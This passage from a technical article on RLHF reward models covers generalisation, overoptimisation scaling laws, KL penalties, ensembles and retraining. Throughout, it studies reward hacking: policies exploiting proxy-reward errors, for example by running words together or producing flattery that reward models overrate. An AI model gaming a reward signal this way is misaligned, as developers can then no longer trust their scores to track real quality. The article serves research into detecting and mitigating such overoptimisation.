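where $C$ depends on how flexible the model is and shrinks as the training set grows. As an invented example, suppose 80% of test pairs have a true gap of at least 1 and $C/\lambda$ is 0.05. With $k = 1$, accuracy is at least 75%. Halving $\lambda$ lowers this guarantee to 70%. Halving all the true gaps instead means that 80% of pairs have a gap of at least 0.5, and with $k = 0.5$ the guarantee is only 60%.

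Pukdee and colleagues then tested the idea on four real datasets. For each dataset, they trained a linear reward head on 10,000 pairs, using unchanged hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and tested it on UltraFeedback. Each row is an average over five random seeds.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Helpful-Harmless) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
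| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP, which comes from Reddit, has the smallest margin but the best coverage of the UltraFeedback comparisons, and it beats both datasets that contain safety comparisons. UltraFeedback does best, with less coverage by this measure than SHP but a larger margin. Neither margin nor coverage alone explains the order of the results.

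Four datasets are a small test of a two-factor explanation, and one comparison goes against it. PKU-SafeRLHF has slightly higher accuracy than HH-RLHF, despite a slightly smaller margin and about a quarter of the connectivity. The margins in the table come from the trained models, but the theory is about true gaps, which nobody can observe. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B relabelled the test set, so the accuracies measure agreement with another reward model.

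In simulations with a known true score, low connectivity reliably went with low accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee accuracy. The measure is more useful for ruling out unsuitable training data than for choosing the best. A developer who finds low connectivity with the intended test prompts has a reason to collect different kinds of comparisons, not just more of the same.

### Limiting drift from the starting model

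Before reward training begins, a language model's hidden states contain much general information about text. Training on one preference dataset may replace some of it with features useful only for that dataset. Le and colleagues' method, ANCHOR, penalizes changes to the hidden states during training. It measures the average squared difference between the model's last-layer hidden states at the response tokens and those of a frozen copy of the starting model, then adds 0.0001 times that difference to the loss. The copy isn't needed after training, so scoring takes no extra compute. In one measured run, training took 14% longer.

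For the Llama student trained on weak HelpSteer3 labels, ANCHOR raised accuracy from 54.4% to 61.2% on Anthropic Helpful and from 68.7% to 71.8% on UltraFeedback. Accuracy on HelpSteer3 itself also rose, from 75.7% to 77.6%. Stopping training early helped less, giving 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful and 70.2% on UltraFeedback. Penalising changes to the weights instead of the hidden states gave 57.1% and 72.9%, which is worse than ANCHOR on Anthropic Helpful but better on UltraFeedback.

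ANCHOR's average benefit is much smaller than its best case. Over all 24 transfers, it reduced the shortfall from 6.4 to 5.4 points. Students trained on the original labels fell 5.2 points short, so ANCHOR removes most of the loss from weak labels but not the larger loss from changing datasets. It can also make transfer worse, as with a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 that scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful with ANCHOR and 59.4% without it.

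Le and colleagues chose which public datasets to use. The nearest evidence from an outside test concerns GRM, an earlier family of reward models that also regularises hidden states. On RM-Bench, which Liu and colleagues built, one Llama 3 version of GRM scored 68.2% overall and 48.6% on the hard pairs. FsfairX, a Llama 3 reward model from other developers, scored 67.0% and 43.3%. The comparison does not control for training data, so it is only weak evidence that the benefit of regularising hidden states carries over to data chosen by someone else.

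### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues tried to make scores less sensitive to wording. They used Llama 3 70B to paraphrase each response $y$ in the training data as $\tilde y$, and added a penalty for scoring the two differently:

$$L = \left(r(x,y) - s\right)^2 + \alpha\left(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\right)^2,$$

where $s$ is the human rating and $\alpha = 10$. For example, if a response with a rating of 3 scores 3.0 and its paraphrase scores 2.5, the first term is zero and the second is $10 \times 0.25 = 2.5$. The table gives accuracy before and after the changes in reWordBench, in per cent.

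| Category | Ordinary training, original / altered | Paraphrase penalty, original / altered |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 / 78.3 | 90.5 / 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 / 54.1 | 66.4 / 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 / 75.3 | 78.9 / 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 / 65.9 | 84.9 / 69.1 |

The penalty reduced the drop in accuracy in every category, even though most of the changes in reWordBench are nothing like paraphrases. But the drop was smaller partly because the penalty also lowered accuracy on the original pairs, by 2 to 6 points. In Safety, the model with the penalty was less accurate on the altered pairs too, possibly because HelpSteer2 contains no explicit safety examples.

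Wu and colleagues also used both reward models to pick the best of 64 responses and to choose responses for fine-tuning. A language-model judge preferred the results from the model with the penalty in up to 59% of cases. This suggests the penalty is useful in practice, but the judge was again Llama 3 70B, so its preferences about wording could have affected both the training data and the verdict. The same team also built reWordBench, so these gains still need testing on changes that others designed.

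### Curating the preference data

Better training data can weaken a shortcut directly, for example by including more pairs in which the shorter response is better. OffsetBias is a preference dataset designed to counter known biases of this kind. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, where style and content conflict, the reward model Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B scored 50.2%, compared with 43.3% for FsfairX, but this was still no better than guessing. In Frick and colleagues' experiment with Chatbot Arena votes, the policy trained with this reward model did better than the starting model. Neither test came from the OffsetBias developers, so the results provide some independent support for curation.

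The two generations of Skywork reward models show how much the choice of test can matter. Both models below use Llama 3.1 8B, but the second trained on a far larger dataset that people and language models curated together.

| Test | Skywork-Reward | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench (2024) | 70.1 | 92.8 | 22.7 |
| RMGAP (2026) | 64.7 | 68.0 | 3.3 |

RM-Bench was already public when Skywork's developers built the second generation, while RMGAP appeared the year after that generation's release. The second generation also improves on RMGAP, but by much less. The smaller gain does not prove that the developers tuned their data to RM-Bench, because the two benchmarks measure different skills. Curation may have improved factual judgment and resistance to being swayed by style more than sensitivity to what a user asks for. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of curation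 from that of more data.

### Separate outputs and generative judges

NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward gives separate scores for correctness and verbosity, which should make it possible to ignore length. Liu and colleagues found that its correctness scores clearly separated good responses from bad ones only in safety. In mathematics and code, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. The model's accuracy on the hard pairs was 56.1%, better than most models in their comparison but low for a model with 340 billion parameters.

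Replacing the scalar head with DPO's implicit score gives inconsistent results. Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches on four training datasets, and the implicit score did better on RM-Bench each time, by 2 to 5 points. Zhou and Li found the opposite on RMGAP for two Tulu 3 models, where the scalar reward model scored 62.7% and the DPO model scored 55.4%.

Some developers expect generative reward models to generalise better because they can reason about each case. The tests by outside researchers do not show this. The three generative models in reWordBench lost about as much accuracy as the scalar ones. On RMGAP, Zhou and Li tried general-purpose language models with several judging methods:

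| Reward model and method | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four correct | Same order for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scalar | 70.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, ranks all four responses together | 69.8 | 49.3 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, scores each response separately | 58.1 | 34.6 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranks all four responses together | 67.8 | 46.8 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, scores each response separately | 52.5 | 29.2 | 42.3 |

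The 235-billion-parameter Qwen model was as accurate as the 8-billion-parameter scalar model only when it ranked all four responses together. With that method, it gave the same order for all three wordings of a prompt only 16% of the time. Scoring responses separately made the order more stable but lowered accuracy by almost 12 points.

These were general-purpose models prompted to act as judges, not trained as reward models, and stronger models exist as of late 2026. A well-trained judge might therefore generalise better. The results show that a larger model does not necessarily give more consistent rankings, and that developers should test any generative judge on several wordings of the same request.

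## What happens when a policy is optimised against the score

When a reward model scores text from an unfamiliar source, it overrates some responses and underrates others, and much of that error cancels out over many responses. Optimising against the score prevents this cancellation because both best-of-N and reinforcement learning favour responses the reward model overrates over equally good ones it underrates. If the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, the policy is overoptimised.

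### How selection collects errors

In the simple case where every score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed error, both with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a random response has an average error of zero. The highest-scoring of 16 responses has an average score of 2.50, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error. This error appears even if all 16 responses resemble the training data, because choosing the highest score favours responses whose error is positive.

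With errors like these, quality still rises with $N$, but half as fast as the score. Other kinds of error do more damage. A second reward model might score 999 in 1,000 responses perfectly and enormously overrate the other one, by amounts that vary so widely that the better of two overrated responses is hardly more likely to score higher. If a batch contains any overrated responses, one of them gets the highest score, and the average quality of these top-scoring responses is 0.

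| $N$ | Average quality, normal errors | Average quality, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The first reward model has a pairwise accuracy of 75% and the second about 99.9%. The second would most likely rank every pair correctly on a 300-pair benchmark, yet it is useless for choosing among 10,000 responses.

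The second model's errors resemble a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that ever stricter selection raises the average quality of the selected responses without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. If the errors have much heavier tails than quality does, that average falls back to its level before selection. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

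### The scaling laws

Tracking true quality while a policy changes would take a great many human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of people. Their "gold" model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained on human comparisons. Gao and colleagues treated its score as true quality and used it to label pairs of responses from the policy, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

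One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" These are some of the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy selected:

| $N$ | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling reply about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
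| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Ten samples were enough to find the right answer, but a larger search replaced it with wrong answers that the proxy scored too highly. Gold scores for a single prompt vary erratically like this, but their average over many prompts follows a smooth curve.

Gao and colleagues describe that curve in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The square root is a natural unit. If scores are normally distributed, raising their average by $m$ standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least $m^2/2$, so with a perfect reward model the gain could grow in a straight line with $d$. The measured gold reward, counted from the starting policy's average, bends away from that line:

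$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how much gold reward the optimisation gains at first, and $\beta$ measures how quickly the gain erodes. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so the researchers doubt that it holds near the start of training.

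Setting the derivatives to zero gives the distance at which gold reward peaks. For best-of-N, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where gold reward equals $\alpha^2/4\beta$. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where gold reward equals $\beta d$.

With invented coefficients of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, best-of-N reaches its peak gold reward of 1.25 at $d = 2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25. Reaching that divergence takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. The gold reward is 0.99 with 16 samples and 1.16 with 60,000, so most of the benefit comes early and the decline is slow. For reinforcement learning with $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold reward peaks at 1.51 when $d \approx 6.05$, a divergence of about 37. At a divergence of about 270, the whole gain is gone. A policy in training can reach that divergence, whereas best-of-N needs almost three times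 as many samples for each further unit.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

#### Model size and data

Larger proxy reward models did predictably better. For best-of-N, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ stayed about the same and $\beta$ fell, which moves the peak further out and makes it higher.

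More comparisons also helped, but less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing, which gives a validation loss of 0.693. Repeating the data helped much less than adding more. The loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes over the same data, and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000.

A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more than a smaller one. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from optimisation, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. This is mildly reassuring, but the evidence dates from 2022 and covers only two policy sizes.

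Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so a safe divergence for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. The two methods' results looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score rather than KL divergence, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

#### Why gold reward falls

Independent, normally distributed errors cannot explain the decline, because with them quality always rises with the score. Heavy-tailed errors could, so Kwa and colleagues looked for them in two open reward models. Starling 7B's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed. Since sampling can miss rare extremes, they also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. If a policy produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time, its KL divergence from the chat model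 would be 13.35, but its average score would rise by less than 0.03. Tails that light would not produce the failure shown in the table.

The remaining errors depend on what the response is like. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike the reward model's training data, where features such as length no longer correlate with quality. Kwa and colleagues similarly suggest that a policy optimised for large errors also picks up features that people dislike. In both accounts, distribution shift and selection combine, because optimisation moves the policy towards unfamiliar text and favours the responses there that the reward model overrates.

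### What a stand-in for people cannot show

The gold reward model scored the pothole above the sponge. It has errors of its own, and if the proxy learned those errors from its labels, optimisation could exploit them while the measured quality went up. The gold and proxy models were also built on GPT-3, so they may share mistakes that comparing their scores would not reveal. Gao and colleagues name this correlation as one reason their results might not transfer to human labels. Shared errors would make the measured decline too small and the apparent peak too late.

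They point to a second gap, between what labellers choose and what they want. If labellers prefer answers that merely look right, the reward model learns to score those answers highly, and no experiment with a gold reward model can detect this.

Results with human preference data show the same divergence between the score and independent judgments. Eisenstein and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of a preference dataset, then optimised a policy against one and scored it with the other. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. Both reward models had the same pre-training data, which probably made the gap look smaller than it was.

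The clearest case is a pair of 1-billion-parameter PPO runs by Huang and colleagues, with KL divergences of about 50 and 85. The KL penalty subtracted about 2.5 and 4.25 points from the policies' rewards, but their rewards after the penalty were still higher. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written references less than 20% of the time. The policy had started to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

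The judge's figure should be read with some caution, because reward models of this size disagreed with GPT-3.5 on most ordinary pairs even before any optimisation. The missing spaces, however, are recognisable as a fault without a judge, since no labeller asked for them and the reward model still gave them high scores.

### Later tests of the laws

Coste, Anwar and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and their proxy reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences served as the gold standard. They also repeated the experiments with 25% of the labels reversed to imitate disagreement among labellers.

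The same pattern also occurs in methods that do not use a separate reward model, such as DPO. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied these methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, and later work describes the same inverted U in their results. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the decline can begin before the first pass over the training data is complete.

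The largest revision concerns data, for which the 2022 experiments gave no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the policy may use. The argument for the $\log M$ part is short. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ different responses, and the labels contain no information about any others. The best a policy can do with that information is to pick the best of those $2M$, and the best of $n$ normally distributed values lies about $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ standard deviations above the average. The paper proves that this holds however one trains the reward model, and that a suitable choice of comparisons achieves the same rate of growth.

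To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the value of $N$ with the highest gold reward. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. The first two curves fit this proxy almost equally well, but for the larger proxies, also with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit significantly better than $\log M$.

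Either way, returns to data diminish quickly. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 25%. The theory also implies that the KL budget should grow with $\log M$. Since best-of-N's divergence is about $\log N - 1$, ten times as many comparisons would justify roughly ten times as many samples. The exact ratio is uncertain because the theory determines how the budget grows but not its level, which has to be found by experiment. Aouad and colleagues did not test human preferences or a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

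### KL penalties and early stopping

The standard defence is the KL penalty. In their 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues varied its strength and found that it had the same effect as stopping early. Gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. At a given distance, a policy trained with a penalty had a higher proxy score but no better gold score. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to training settings.

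A penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimisation can also prevent much of the improvement. With a single reward model and 25% label noise, Coste and colleagues needed a penalty strength of 0.2 to stop PPO from overoptimising, and the final policy was noticeably worse than the best they got with other methods.

No single KL divergence is safe for every model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared the usual KL penalty, which kept training stable, with an objective that rewards varied output and does not refer to the starting model. Under the second objective, a 2.8-billion-parameter policy became severely overoptimised at KL divergences that 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter policies reached without immediate collapse.

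The KL penalty would fail if the reward model's errors were heavy-tailed. Suppose the starting policy writes a certain kind of nonsense once in a million responses, and the reward model overrates it by 1,000 points. A policy that writes it once in a hundred responses gains 10 points of average score at a KL divergence of only 0.08. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require a divergence of 50. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the score is heavy-tailed, some policy can reach any given average score with an arbitrarily small divergence. Their measurements suggest that current reward models do not have heavy-tailed scores, and they do not claim that training would find such a policy. The penalty therefore works only because the reward model's errors are light-tailed, which developers rarely check.

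A developer who wants to stop optimising when quality peaks cannot detect the peak from the score being optimised. A second reward model can reveal it if it differs enough from the first. Eisenstein and colleagues pre-trained T5 language models five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned five reward models from each run. When one of these reward models was used to select responses by best-of-N, others from the same pre-training run overrated the selected responses, while those from other runs scored them significantly lower. A held-out reward model built on the same base model will therefore tend to show the peak too late. Periodic human judgments, or a judge built on a different base model, are safer.

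### Ensembles

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the scores. The hope is that if one model scores a response too highly, the others will not. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest, and taking the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
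|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, overrated by one member | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1, 6.0 | 2.80 | 1.9 | 1.52 |
| Good | 2.4, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.6 | 2.50 | 2.4 | 2.50 |

The mean picks the poor response and the two conservative rules pick the good one.

In best-of-N with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles of five 44-million-parameter reward models improved the final gold score by about 30% over the average single model. With 25% of labels reversed, the improvement was about 75%. The conservative rules showed no overoptimisation in either case, but averaging the ensemble's scores still led to a decline in the gold score under noisy labels. In PPO, the conservative rules reduced the decline, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it. This penalty was a twentieth of the strength a single reward model needed and barely reduced performance.

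Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one expression. If uncertainty about a response's score is a distribution, the cautious score to use under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ is

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right].$$

This approaches the mean score when $\beta$ is large and the lowest score when $\beta$ is small. In between, it is close to the mean minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance. With $\beta = 1$, the overrated response in the table scores 2.22 and the good one 2.50. With $\beta = 0.05$, a common setting, the overrated response scores 1.97, which is almost its lowest score. The choice among the rules is therefore partly a choice of KL penalty strength.

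### Why ensemble members share errors

Eisenstein and colleagues judged ensembles less favourably. Reward models from different pre-training runs had almost the same accuracy on held-out pairs, but chose a different best-of-16 response more than half the time. Ensembles of these models generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seed, and both beat single reward models. But ensembles did not prevent bad habits that every member rewarded. Policies tuned for factual consistency still wrote summaries that were too short, policies tuned for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants used formulaic layouts.

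Part of the disagreement comes from the labels. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward model both labelled the data and measured the result, and the only noise came from randomly flipped labels. Ensemble members are likely to fit random noise differently, so averaging helps. Human labels also contain consistent patterns, such as a mild preference for longer answers, and every member trained on the same comparisons will learn them. These shared errors are closer to what developers face.

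A formula from survey statistics shows what shared errors cost. If the errors of $J$ reward models have equal variance and an average correlation of $\rho$, the ensemble's mean is as reliable as that of

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent models. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, measured the errors of four reward models relative to a held-out judge and found an effective size of about 1.5. Under the formula, that corresponds to a correlation of 0.56. Four independent models would halve the typical error, but these four reduce it by about 18%. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the effective size above 1.8. The held-out judge's own errors count as shared errors in this measurement, so the true figure may be somewhat better.

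Measuring disagreement among the members does not detect an error they all share. If all five overrate flattery by two points, their scores agree perfectly and the variance penalty is zero. Afrin and Shihab prove that such an error cannot be detected from the members' scores alone, because the scores would be the same if flattering responses really were two points better. Detecting it requires outside evidence about quality, such as a human judgment or a checker.

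They also tested ensembles on school mathematics problems with known answers, choosing among 32 attempts by a very small language model. Selecting by the mean score of five reward models gave a correct answer for 10% of problems, where perfect selection would have reached about 37%. That was about 3 percentage points better than the average single reward model, and no other way of combining the scores was clearly better than the mean. The test had only 120 problems and the language model was usually wrong, so the results cannot rule out modest differences between the ways of combining scores.

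*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves the corresponding result for the policy. If the ensemble members' errors average out to zero, the trained policy's true reward approaches the best achievable at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ members, so halving the remaining gap takes about four times as many members. If the members share a bias, the policy instead approaches the one that is best for the biased score, and enlarging the ensemble makes that outcome more certain.

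### Weight averaging

Scoring with an ensemble of five reward models takes five times the computation of scoring with one. Weight averaging, which Ramé and colleagues applied to reward models in 2024, replaces the ensemble with a single model whose parameters are the averages of the members' parameters. This works only if the members start from the same pre-trained model, since otherwise the same parameter may have a different function in each. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the technique has therefore been limited to ensembles whose members differ only in fine-tuning, the less diverse of the two kinds of ensemble they study.

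When the ensemble members' parameters are close together, the averaged model's score is approximately the mean of their scores, so weight averaging should reduce errors that differ between members but keep those they share. It also leaves only one score per response, so a developer can no longer use the lowest score or penalise disagreement between members. Its main advantage is that it gives some of the benefit of an ensemble but takes only as much compute to run as one reward model.

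### Bounded and reshaped scores

Another approach is to cap the score or pass it through a function that flattens out, which limits how much a policy can gain from rare, enormous errors. In the example of the one-in-a-million nonsense, a policy that writes it 1% of the time would gain at most about 0.05 points with a cap of 5, instead of about 10.

Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded score rules out the catastrophic case, but they warn that a cap hides extreme values in true quality, if there are any. A trading program with capped rewards, for example, might be penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one. They also warn against applying a sigmoid to the policy's average score instead of to each response's score, because the benefit of raising the average soon levels off. When errors are heavy-tailed, the optimal policy can then get nearly all of that benefit from a few wildly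 overrated responses while otherwise staying close to the starting model, with no gain in quality.

These arguments are theoretical and come without experiments on capped scores. They also concern a kind of error that Kwa and colleagues did not find in the reward models they tested. The proxy scores in the riddle were all below 1, so any cap loose enough to be useful would have left the tornado scoring higher than the sponge. Like a sigmoid, a flattening function also compresses scores more for some prompts than for others. A cap is easy to add and guards against extreme scores, but there is little reason to expect it to stop ordinary overoptimisation.

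### Retraining on fresh comparisons

Unlike the remedies described so far, retraining gives the reward model new information. Developers collect human comparisons of the current policy's responses, train a new reward model on data that includes them, and continue optimising the policy. If the policy has found something that the old reward model overrates, the new comparisons contain examples of it, which labellers can mark down.

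Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, gold reward should rise by

$$\beta\, d \log k.$$

In the earlier example with $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold reward peaks at 1.51 when $d = 6.05$. Retraining the reward model once, halfway to that distance, would raise the gold reward at $d = 6.05$ to 2.56. This estimate assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. It cannot hold for many stages, because the formula fails at short distances.

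*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested the procedure in AlpacaFarm, a simulated version of RLHF. Overoptimisation tended to decrease from one round to the next as the reward models came closer to the true preferences, but performance gains shrank. Restarting each round from the original policy was reliable, though it limited how far the policy could develop. Policies that started a round in other ways often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, even with a better reward model. A developer who retrains the reward model should therefore keep the original policy, or an early checkpoint, to return to.

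Fresh comparisons may also help more than the slow growth with $\log M$ suggests. The proof by Aouad and colleagues assumes that the pairs are chosen before anything is known about their quality. Comparisons of an optimised policy's responses break that assumption, because earlier labels have already steered the policy towards high-scoring text. Aouad and colleagues list this kind of adaptive collection as an open extension of their theory. How much it helps in practice still depends on the labellers. If they rate flattery or confident mistakes as highly as the old reward model did, the new one will learn to score them highly too.
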